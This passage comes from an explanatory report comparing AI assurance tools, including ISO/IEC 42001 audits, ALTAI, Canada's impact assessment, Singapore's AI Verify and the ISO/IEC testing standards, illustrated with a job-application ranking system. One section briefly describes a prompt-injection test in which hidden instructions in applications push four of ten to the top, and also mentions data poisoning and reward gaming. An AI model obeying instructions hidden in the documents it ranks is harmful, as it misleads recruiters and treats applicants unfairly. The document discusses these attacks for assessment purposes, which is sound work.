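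If a system misses its criteria, the organisation should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies" of its intended use, its performance requirements and its effects on people. The vendor could respond to a bad result by retraining the model, telling customers not to use it for warehouse jobs, or lowering the requirement. The guidance also allows an organisation to define in advance which circumstances excuse poor performance, such as blurred images for a vision system. Such an exemption is reasonable for a camera in fog, but exempting "short applications typed on a phone" would remove most of the retailer's warehouse applicants from the assessment.

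Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation chooses the tests, data, metric and release criteria, and decides what happens after a failure. Methods for particular tests are in other documents, such as the ISO/IEC 42119 series.

Accuracy reaches level 2 for specification, because performance monitoring is part of the minimum in A.6.2.6 and the guidance adds acceptable error rates. The F1 score is only an example, so accuracy does not reach level 3. Fairness is at level 1. Annex B recommends that a company that names fairness as an objective carry it through to verification and validation, perhaps by requiring a specific testing tool, but a company may choose other objectives. Robustness is also at level 1. Annex B lists it among the limitations to document and refers readers to a technical report on neural networks. Security is at level 1 too, because the guidance recommends identifying threats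 such as data poisoning (tampering with the training data) but does not ask for a test of whether an attack would succeed.

NIST's framework is more specific on the last three, since it has a subcategory for evaluating security and another for fairness. Overall, ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard, is less specific than NIST's framework about what to test.

### The certification audit

Private certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits and issue the certificates. In most countries, a national accreditation body checks that they are competent and impartial. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, an organization seeking certification in the United Kingdom must meet ISO/IEC 42001, while the certification body must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. ISO/IEC 42006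 is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025).

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors study documents to understand the design of the management system and see whether the client is ready. In stage 2 they check whether the client has put the system into practice and follows its own policies and procedures. Stage 1 typically takes a day or two and stage 2 one to three weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*. Auditors normally return for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and for recertification in the third.

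NABCB, India's accreditation board, prints the requirements of both rulebooks side by side in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form for certification bodies. Auditors gather evidence by sampling, and must tell the client at the closing meeting that this makes their conclusions somewhat uncertain. They must at least conduct interviews, observe processes and activities, and review documents and records. They don't have to rerun tests on the AI system. Auditors may use other methods, so one could ask an engineer to repeat a test while the auditor watches, but a certification body can meet the requirement without this.

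Suppose the vendor released 12 versions of its product in a year. The auditor picks three, asks for the test plan and results of each, and interviews the engineer who approved them. If one version has no results, the auditor records a nonconformity. If all three files are complete, and one contains a score below target and a manager's signed decision to restrict the product to office jobs, the vendor has followed its procedure.

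Bad results can still count against the vendor, because one aim of an audit under ISO/IEC 42006 is to determine whether the client has achieved the objectives of its management system. A vendor that has formally promised 90% agreement and keeps delivering 74% would have to explain the shortfall. A vendor that has promised only to "improve continually" would find it easier to show that it had met its objective. The audit therefore gives a company some reason to meet its stated targets, but also a reason to set modest ones.

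The client must tell the certification body beforehand if it wants to withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the body decides it cannot audit the management system properly without this material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. Auditors may therefore look quite deeply into a system, though how much they would understand depends on the auditor.

ISO/IEC sets minimum qualifications for each auditor:

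- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a minimum of one year with AI
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of management system auditing, or three such audits, in the past five years

The team as a whole must also know about machine learning, bias and data quality, and be familiar with ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005. A person with a year of AI experience should notice that a test report is missing, but is less certain to notice that the test data came from the wrong kind of job, which was the flaw in the vendor's evidence.

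Auditors who notice the problem may record it but may not suggest a remedy. A certification body may not advise its clients on AI management or carry out their internal audits, and the people who did the audit may not decide on the certificate. Before issuing the certificate, the body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity, but it needs only a credible plan for correcting a minor one.

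### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Clients may not put the certification mark on a product, its packaging or a laboratory test report. A vendor that wants a mark for its product needs a separate scheme under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certification, although such a scheme can use the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

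The certificate must also identify its scope and the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on. For example, A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere refers to version 1.2 of the Statement, dated 4 June 2025, and is valid from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028. A buyer cannot learn from a version number which controls the company left out, so the retailer would have to ask for the Statement itself. The vendor is only required to make the necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

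Microsoft is one certified developer. Its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* gives the scope of one certification as "Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat", the company's AI assistants for office work. This means that auditors examined how Microsoft manages AI in connection with those two services, not that they measured how often Copilot summarises a document wrongly. Microsoft blurs the difference a little when it invites customers to rely on "certified AI services", since the certificate applies to the management system behind the services. The company also holds certification for Microsoft Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, its collection of models for business customers.

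A supplier's certificate does not extend to its customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* that they are not "automatically certified by association", though it expects its certificate to make their own certification easier. If the vendor of the job-application system runs its model on a certified cloud service, the audit behind that certificate did not cover the vendor.

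Companies describe their certificates in broader terms than auditors do. Anthropic (2025) announced that its certificate provides independent validation of a framework that includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can confirm that a developer has such a testing process and follows it, but not how the developer's models performed. An article from the policy institute CEPA describes the certificate more precisely, as confirming a process for managing AI risks but not guaranteeing that ChatGPT will be accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias.

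The same article lists OpenAI among the certified companies. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists three audit programmes for enterprise products, none of which is ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have obtained a certificate later or for another part of its business. A buyer can settle such questions only by looking at the certificate.

### Whether certification changes results

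Certified companies might build better systems because they plan and check more carefully, even if a certificate contains no test results. Testing this would require comparing certified companies with similar uncertified ones, before and after certification, using the same measure of errors or harm. There has been little time for such a comparison. AWS, which describes itself as the first major cloud provider to announce accredited certification, did so in November 2024. It completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. This means the auditors found no fault with how AWS manages AI, but it doesn't show that AWS's services make fewer mistakes than before.

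Older management system standards have a longer record. *Quality Management and Job Quality*, a 2010 study by David Levine and Michael Toffel, examined ISO 9001 using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business than non-adopters, and those that survived had faster growth in sales and employment. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. These results cover the companies and their workers, but do not show whether customers received better products, which the retailer would want to know about its vendor.

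A 2005 study of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, comes closer. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash analysed more than 3,000 facilities that US law treats as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after adjusting for each facility's earlier emissions, its record of obeying the law and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more inclined to seek certification. These adjustments can fail, because well-run plants may differ from badly run ones in ways the data don't capture.

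The finding is relevant because ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets no limits on results and lets each organisation choose its own targets. It suggests that a standard of this type can accompany real improvement. But the facilities in the study also answered to a regulator, and their emissions could be compared in common units. AI developers choose their own metrics under ISO/IEC 42001, so a company's system can improve on those metrics while getting worse in ways that nobody measures.

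## What do self-assessment checklists ask, and which of them include tests?

A self-assessment checklist needs no outside auditor, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The European ALTAI consists only of questions. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment also converts the answers into a score, which determines what a government department must do next. Singapore's AI Verify includes software that runs tests on the model.

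### The European list

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, builds on the group's 2019 ethics guidelines. More than 350 stakeholders piloted an earlier version, according to the European Commission's *AI HLEG*, and the group also held fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The final list has seven requirements. The right-hand column paraphrases one question under each, applied to the retailer's job-application system.

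| Requirement | A question for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Could recruiters come to rely too heavily on the ranking? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Did anyone attack the system to find its weaknesses? |
| Privacy and data governance | Did you consider how using applicants' data affects their privacy? |
| Transparency | Can you trace which data and which model led to a rejection? |
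| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Did you ask older or disabled people what would be fair? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Did you consult the recruiters before introducing the system? |
| Accountability | Could an independent third party audit the system? |

The group recommends that people from across the organisation answer together, including developers, lawyers, managers, purchasing staff and those who will use the system. They may skip questions that do not apply and add others. Before they start, they should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers matters such as discrimination by age or sex.

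Most of the questions begin with "Could the AI system", which requires the team to imagine a harm, or "Did you", which requires it to report whether it has taken a particular step. A few, such as how long the provider will supply security updates, need more than a yes or no. The printed list has no points and no pass mark.

### Robustness and safety in ALTAI

Technical robustness and safety is the requirement closest to testing. Its questions cover security, general safety, accuracy and reliability.

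On security, the team reports whether the system has a cybersecurity certificate or complies with a security standard. This is one of the few questions where a "yes" may rest on somebody else's examination. The team also reports whether it has considered data poisoning, model evasion (an input that looks normal to a person but that the model misclassifies) and model inversion. In the question, model inversion means working out the model's parameters, but in the glossary it means working out information about the training data, which for the vendor would include past applicants' files. A team that read only the question could rule out exposure of the parameters without considering exposure of the training data.

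The safety questions are about preparation. They cover whether the team has defined risks, metrics and risk levels for each use of the system, and whether it has planned for faults, for instance with a duplicate system that can take over. They also cover whether the team has a way to decide when a change to the system calls for a new review, which matters for a vendor that releases a new version every month.

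ALTAI has five main questions on accuracy. Two are whether low accuracy could do damage and whether the data are up to date and representative of the setting in which the system will work. The retailer would have to answer "no" to the question about data for warehouse jobs. The other three are whether the team monitors and documents accuracy, whether using the system could invalidate the data or assumptions behind it, and whether users know what accuracy to expect. None of the five requires the team to state how accurate the system is. A footnote says that accuracy may be the wrong measure for some applications and suggests looking at false positives, false negatives and the F1 score, which ISO/IEC's guidance also uses as an example.

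The reliability questions cover verification and validation methods, tested fallback plans and a procedure for results in which the system has low confidence. The list also includes a question about whether systems that keep learning while in use might find unusual ways to score well on their objective. For example, a ranking system that learns from recruiters' clicks might start to favour the applications that recruiters can read fastest.

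Under a separate requirement on fairness, the team reports whether it tested for specific groups, considered more than one definition of fairness and asked the affected communities which definition was right. It also reports whether it used "quantitative analysis or metrics" to test the definition it chose. These questions would lead the retailer to consider demographic parity and equalized odds, but would not help it choose between them.

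### What an honest "yes" establishes

One of the security questions is "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" Two vendors can both honestly answer "yes" even if one tests far less and doesn't fix the faults it finds. Suppose both sell systems that rank job applications. At the first, two engineers spend an afternoon hiding instructions in ten applications. Four of the ten rise to the top of the ranking, and the engineers note the problem but release the product anyway. The second vendor pays a security firm to attack its system for three weeks, fixes the faults and has the firm attack it again.

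A buyer who sees only the answer learns that somebody attacked the system at least once, but not how many attacks there were, how many succeeded or whether the vendor has changed the model since then. A "yes" to a question that begins "Did you put in place a process" tells the buyer even less, because the team may not have used the process yet.

A "no" is often more informative than a "yes". A team that has never heard of data poisoning will learn of it from the list and realize that they have not checked for it. The High-Level Expert Group on AI says its aim is to encourage reflection that leads to action. It does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

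### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is also a questionnaire, but federal departments must complete it and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a policy that took effect in 2019, requires this.

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020 that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies even if an official makes the final decision or the software follows fixed rules instead of using machine learning. Systems that run only in a test environment are exempt, but pilots that affect real people are covered. The directive does not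 apply to some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency and the Canadian Armed Forces.

The guide's examples of systems within scope include a tool that screens résumés and picks candidates for interview. A department that bought the retailer's job-application system would therefore have to complete the questionnaire.

The retailer could choose to do so. The online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* is open source, and anyone may use or adapt it. The government also encourages its departments to follow the directive voluntarily when they use AI for purposes it doesn't cover, such as supporting policy decisions. *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the legal publisher Chambers and Partners, describes the federal tools as practical benchmarks for organisations that use AI.

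### How the answers become a score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version of the questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures that reduce or manage the risk. Each answer earns points, which add up to a raw impact score for the risk questions and a separate score for the mitigation questions.

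| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

Questions about the algorithm account for only 9% of the raw impact score, while those about data and about the decision's possible effects on people account for 63%. This weighting is reasonable for a tool that measures how much is at stake, since a simple formula that decides who receives a benefit can do more harm than a complicated model that sorts mail.

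Mitigation affects the result through a single rule. With R as the raw impact score and M as the mitigation score, the current score C is:

C = R, if M is less than 80% of its maximum

C = 0.85 × R, if M is 80% of its maximum or more

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) 26% to 50%, Level III (high) 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) 76% to 100%.

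If a department's answers about the job-application system give it a raw score of 93 out of 169, or 55%, the project would be at Level III before any deduction. If its answers about mitigation earn 63 of 77 points, or 82%, the department may deduct 15% of the raw score. This lowers the score to 0.85 × 55% = 46.75%, which puts the project at Level II.

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a project needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the deduction, and one with 61 gets none. The deduction can move a project from Level III to Level II only if its raw score is below about 59%, so a project at 65% would stay at Level III even with a perfect mitigation score.

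The instructions tell teams to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. For example, a department that has not checked how its system performs for people with disabilities could get a lower impact score than one that has checked and found a problem.

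### What the impact level changes

Some of the department's duties depend on the impact level. The examples below come from the 2023 text of the directive, which the government amended in June 2025. The peer review requirements also appear in the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
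| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | Treasury Board |

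In the example, the 15% deduction would not change the peer review requirements. However, the system could then reject applicants without a person making the final decision, and the department would no longer need its deputy head's approval. The mitigation measures that earned the deduction might justify these looser requirements, but the department reported those measures itself.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists testing and monitoring outcomes among the baseline duties, so they apply at every level, even Level I. Under the 2023 text, a department must develop processes for testing the data and the model for unintended bias before launch, and for monitoring outcomes afterwards. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments also test for accuracy before launch, and that they record complaints and each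 time staff overrule the system. The amendments of June 2025 strengthened testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 proposal specifies a metric, a sample size or an acceptable result.

The impact score is calculated from a department's answers about its project. Two departments that described their projects in the same way would therefore receive the same score, even if one's system agreed with recruiters on 92% of applications and the other's on 74%. Test results can influence the answers, because some questions concern expected performance and how the system performs for different groups. But the department has to be ready to produce documentary evidence only "upon request".

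A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that the answers match the system it built. It must also review the answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes how the questions and scoring have changed over the years, and the officials responsible for the tool call it a work in progress. Percentage scores from older assessments may therefore not be comparable with recent ones.

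### Peer review of the answers

At Level II and above, reviewers from outside the project check the answers before launch. They should have at least five years of relevant work experience, or an equivalent mix of education and experience, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. They first check the answers against the available information to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that require an updated questionnaire, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. At Level IV, the reviewers must write at least two independent reports.

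Peer reviewers should have access to the model where possible. They look at evidence such as performance metrics and bias tests and judge whether the model suits its purpose "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so they don't have to rerun any tests. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't require reruns either, but a peer review covers one system, and the department has to publish the report or a plain-language summary. A retailer could learn more from such a report than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

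The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide deals with this through declarations of conflicts of interest and advises departments to look for experts elsewhere. A harder problem is that the answers to the questionnaire determine whether a review takes place. If a team underestimates the risks and is placed at Level I, no peer reviewer will look at its answers. Members of the public still can, because the department must publish the results at every level.

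One set of the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning system for managing a claims workload. The system received a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, so the current score was also 30. That made the system Level I, with no peer review and no requirement to notify the people affected. Readers can follow this arithmetic in the published document, but the scores don't measure how often the system misjudges a claim.

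### AI Verify in Singapore

AI Verify contains both a questionnaire and software for testing models. Singapore launched it in May 2022 to assess AI systems objectively and "in a verifiable way", according to *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 16 assessment frameworks. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency responsible for it, open-sourced the code in 2023 and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it further.

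The questionnaire part consists of process checks for 11 principles, including transparency, safety, security, fairness and human oversight. For each check, the company states whether it has taken a certain step, as in ALTAI, but it also points to a document as evidence.

The software part tests fairness, explainability and robustness. A company runs it on its own computers, with its own model and test data.

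- For fairness, the software compares error rates between groups, such as the share of qualified applicants whom the system rejects. A decision tree helps the user choose among several metrics.
- For explainability, it calculates how much each input contributed to the model's output. If an applicant's postcode turns out to have a strong influence on the ranking, the vendor has a reason to investigate.
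- For robustness, it alters the test data, for example by blurring images or adding noise, and compares the model's performance before and after.

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the system rejected the same share of qualified people in both age groups, but the false discovery rate, the share of shortlisted applicants who are not qualified, differs. It is 12.7% for older applicants (14 of 110) and 8.6% for younger ones (18 of 210). Recruiters who notice that a larger share of the older people on the shortlist are unsuitable may start to distrust the system's recommendations for that group. The software can calculate the gap of about four percentage points, but the company has to decide whether it is acceptable.

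The 2023 version works with common supervised classification and regression models, which learn from examples with known answers to sort items into categories or predict a number. The data must be tables or images, but a job application is mostly text. The vendor could use these tests if its model ranked applicants from a table with columns such as years of experience and driving licence, but not if a large language model read their letters.

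The finished report combines the test results, shown as charts and figures, with the answers to the process checks. A buyer who receives it can see a measured gap between groups instead of a statement that the vendor tested for bias. AI Verify does not set ethical standards or thresholds for passing, so a system gets a report whether its results are good or bad. IMDA does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from bias.

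### Tests for language models and the assurance pilot

In 2024, the AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot, a separate open-source toolkit for large language models that combines benchmarks with red-teaming. In a benchmark, the toolkit sends the model a fixed set of prompts and scores the replies with a chosen metric. The red-teaming tools help people write and vary hostile prompts. Some benchmarks grade the score from A to E to make it easier to read, but no rule forbids a company from releasing a model with an E.

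The retailer would learn little about the finished product from a benchmark of the model alone, because the product also contains the vendor's instructions, a document reader and a ranking step. IMDA and the foundation looked at finished products in the 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, which brought together 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms. They published their findings that May.

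The report found that participants had to work out what mattered in each application before they could test it. They could seldom rely on ready-made test data and often had to create their own. They also learned more when they tested intermediate steps as well as the final output. In the job-application system, this would mean checking whether the document reader extracts work experience correctly before checking whether the ranking is fair. Many used another language model to score outputs, which the report recommends doing carefully, including by comparing the scores with human judgments.

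The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test such applications, and of where they run into difficulty. Its results are weak evidence of how reliable generative AI applications are in general, because the deployers volunteered and each pair chose tests for its own application, so the results cannot be combined into a common score.

### Two other tools

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, first released its AI and data protection risk toolkit in 2021. An organisation uses it to rate risks to people's rights at each stage of the AI life cycle and record what it will do about them. The toolkit includes practical steps but no test software. The ICO now expects organisations that automate hiring decisions to test regularly for bias and review it monthly, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. Microsoft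 published its Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template in 2022. A product team uses it to describe each intended use, the people it could affect and the possible harms. This helps the team decide what to test, but the template includes no tests.

### Who chooses the evidence

People who assess their own system choose the evidence as well as the answers. The vendor could rely on its 2,000 office-job applications for ALTAI, the Canadian questionnaire and AI Verify, and get a favourable assessment each time. It could do this without lying if it believed that office applications were representative enough, and it has a commercial reason to believe so. Software does not remove the problem, because a company that runs the tests on its own computers can try several datasets and show a buyer only the best result.

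One argument for self-assessment is that insiders know the system best and can start early. Canadian departments must complete their questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase, when they can still easily change the data or drop the project. Outside testers usually start once there is a system to test. This is a good argument for using a checklist to find problems, but it doesn't give a buyer any reason to trust the answers.

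Another reply is that outsiders can check a self-assessment. Canada has gone furthest in allowing this, publishing the results and, from Level II, reviews. An applicant or a journalist can then challenge an implausible answer, but they usually can't run the system to find out whether it is wrong.

A vendor's own AI Verify report may contain more information about the product than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, even though an outside body issues the certificate. The retailer could reasonably prefer the report if it also knew which test data the vendor had used.

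The objection is therefore strongest when a company presents its own answers as proof to others, and much weaker when a team uses the questions to find gaps in its work. The assurance pilot suggests that a company could address the stronger objection by having an outside specialist help design and run the tests. The retailer could get some of the same benefit by asking the vendor to run AI Verify or a similar tool on the retailer's own warehouse applications.

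### Level of specification

In these ratings, each checklist question counts as a request to do what it describes. The ratings for Canada cover the questionnaire together with the 2023 directive and the guide for peer reviewers. The ratings for Singapore cover AI Verify's original software, not Moonshot.

| Tool | Accuracy | Robustness | Fairness | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
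| Algorithmic Impact Assessment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Verify | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

ALTAI reaches level 2 throughout because its questions cover monitoring accuracy, testing reliability, measuring fairness and attacking the system. It goes no higher because the team using it chooses every method.

The Canadian tool has the lowest ratings of the three, although it is the only mandatory one. Fairness is at level 2 because departments must test for bias. Accuracy would also reach level 2 under the wording proposed in 2024. Robustness appears mainly in the guide, under which reviewers should look for evidence that it was tested. For security, the directive requires a risk assessment but not a trial attack.

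AI Verify is at level 3 for fairness and robustness because its software fixes how to calculate the results. It is at level 2 for accuracy because the software measures performance only as part of the robustness test. For security, it has only process checks. Moonshot would also be at level 3 for the properties its benchmarks measure. Its grades come close to level 4, but a company can release a model whatever grade it gets.

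## Which technical standards describe how to test an AI system?

AI Verify includes its own calculations. The other frameworks leave the calculations to separate technical standards, and no framework described so far requires an organisation to use a particular standard. A company can achieve all of NIST's outcomes with test methods of its own. ALTAI includes a question about compliance with security standards, but a team can answer "no" and continue. Canada's directive requires departments to test for bias but doesn't specify a method.

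The only other document that ISO/IEC 42001 makes part of its requirements (a "normative reference") is the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989. It mentions ISO/IEC TS 4213, on classification performance, in its guidance on monitoring, which an organisation may replace with its own. The vendor of the job-application system could therefore obtain a certificate without anyone on its staff having read a test standard.

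Test standards cite each other more strictly. For example, the draft of ISO/IEC 42119-3 lists TS 25058, guidance on evaluating the quality of AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2024), as a normative reference. This affects only organisations that have already chosen to follow ISO/IEC 42119-3. The retailer could require its vendor to follow a test standard by writing it into the contract, but it would first have to know what the standard covers.

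### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

ISO/IEC 42119 is a series on testing AI. Its parts are technical specifications (TS), which ISO and IEC publish when a subject is still too unsettled for a full international standard. Only one of the four parts described here is finished.

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Applying general software test standards to AI | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Formal methods, simulation and evaluation | Second final draft, registered for approval in February 2026 |
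| 7 | Red-teaming | Approved project, registered in April 2025 |
| 8 | Generative systems that turn a text prompt into text | Approved project with a working group draft |

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) is a 34-page guide to applying the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series to AI systems. It adds a way to choose among the methods in that series. Testers identify the risks of the system and its development, then select the practices and techniques that address those risks.

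For the job-application system, one risk is that the training data came mostly from office jobs, which calls for a test of the data. Another is that a new version might rank people differently for no good reason, which calls for a test of the model. ISO/IEC's Part 2 has one group of specialist test types for data and another for models, alongside the common types that suit any software. An annex contains an example risk assessment.

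AI systems are hard to test because the correct output is often unknown. For example, nobody can say exactly where an applicant belongs in a ranking of 1,000. Metamorphic testing, one of the techniques in the 29119 series, compares two outputs instead. The tester changes something that should make no difference, such as the applicant's surname, and checks that the rank stays the same. A large shift reveals a fault even if the tester doesn't know the correct rank.

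Part 2 also describes coverage measures, which show how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. In ordinary software, testers might count the share of program lines that ran at least once. For a neural network, they can count the share of units that at least one test activated. High coverage means that the tests left few parts of the system unused, whether or not the system gave good answers.

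Two vendors that follow Part 2 can choose different tests because each starts from its own list of risks. For example, a vendor that does not recognise warehouse applications as a risk will not select a test for them.

Part 3 covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, which ISO/IEC call verification and validation analysis. They use this term for work that complements testing but does not include it. Members voted on a first final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between July and September 2025, and it went back to the committee in October. A second final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3*, reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026. The details here come from the first final draft.

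Formal methods rely on mathematical proof. Simulation places the system in an artificial environment, and is most useful for machines such as autonomous cars and surgical robots, where a failed test in the real world could injure someone. It also lets engineers repeat rare situations as often as they like. Simulation requires at least a prototype, whereas engineers can start using formal methods earlier.

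Evaluation covers statistical analysis, benchmarking and the study of explanations. One annex deals with calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A common measure is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort the model's decisions into groups by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps according to group size:

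ECE = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of decisions in group k and N is the total. Suppose the job-application system makes 200 decisions with 90% confidence and gets 160 of them right (80%), and makes 100 decisions with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The error is (200 ÷ 300) × 0.10 + (100 ÷ 300) × 0, or about 0.07. Recruiters who reread only the low-confidence decisions would be relying on a confidence figure that is too high for the decisions they don't reread.

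Under ISO/IEC standards, an organisation may assess an AI system with formal methods, simulation, evaluation or a combination, depending on its requirements and the system. The standards do not prescribe one approach for all AI systems.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is meant to cover how to plan, carry out and report a red-teaming exercise on any type of AI system. If the final text includes procedures for recording attacks and their results, a buyer could learn much more from a vendor's claim to have followed Part 7 than from a "yes" answer in ALTAI.

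Part 8 would apply to the job-application system if the vendor had built it on a large language model that writes a short assessment of each applicant. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* is to include requirements, guidance and methods for interpreting results. Singapore proposed the project, and *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), from the government agency Enterprise Singapore, describes it as the first international standard of its kind for generative AI. Part 8 builds on Part 7, which is also unfinished, and depends on it for its treatment of red-teaming.

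### Classification performance and bias

Standards that cover a single property specify more exactly what to calculate. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (TS 4213, 2022) specifies how to measure the performance of systems that sort items into classes, such as the job-application system, which shortlists or rejects people.

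Most such measures start from a confusion matrix, a table that compares the system's decisions with the accepted answers. For the earlier example of 1,000 applicants it looks like this:

| | Qualified, according to recruiters | Not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 288 | 32 |
| Rejected | 72 | 608 |

These four numbers give a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 score of about 0.85. They also give accuracy in the narrow sense, the share of all decisions that are correct, which is (288 + 608) ÷ 1,000, or 89.6%.

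That figure is less impressive when compared with a system that rejects everybody, which would be right about all 640 unqualified applicants and so reach 64% accuracy with a recall of zero. If only 20 applicants in 1,000 were qualified, rejecting everybody would be 98% accurate. A vendor can hide a useless product by reporting accuracy alone, so a buyer should ask for the whole matrix.

TS 4213 gives engineers a shared way to calculate and report such measures, but it doesn't set a value that a system must reach. A single minimum could hardly suit every use, because the specification applies equally to shortlisting job applicants and finding tumours in scans. ISO/IEC marked it for revision in October 2025.

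Two ISO/IEC documents deal with bias. TR 24027, from 2021, is a technical report, which contains information but no requirements. It describes ways to measure bias, including demographic parity and equalized odds. TS 12791, from 2024, covers ways to reduce unwanted bias in classification and regression over the AI system's life cycle, such as changing the training data or adjusting the model. A team can use TR 24027 to calculate the 7.5-percentage-point gap between older and younger applicants' shortlisting rates, and TS 12791 to look for ways to narrow it. Neither document sets a general limit on the size of such a gap.

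### Statistical checks of robustness

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview, Part 2 covers formal methods, and Part 3 covers statistical methods. Part 3 is still a draft, which the British Standards Institution released in February as *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026).

In a statistical check, engineers change a sample of inputs, run the system on them and count how often the result changes. Suppose the vendor introduces random spelling errors into 1,000 applications, and 12 of them move on or off the shortlist. The estimated failure rate is 1.2%, and with 95% confidence the true rate lies between roughly 0.7% and 2.1%. The vendor then has to decide whether a failure rate in that range is acceptable.

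If a test of 1,000 applications finds no wrong changes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of trials. An employer with a million applications a year could then have up to about 3,000 wrong changes.

The result also depends on which changes the engineers sampled. Random spelling errors resemble the mistakes of careless applicants, not deliberate attempts to deceive the system. If one in a million variants of an application fools the model, a random sample of 1,000 variants will almost certainly miss it. An attacker needs only one such variant and may find it by searching systematically.

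### Formal checks and the interval example

A formal check covers every input within a stated range, including those that nobody would think of trying. The simplest version works with intervals.

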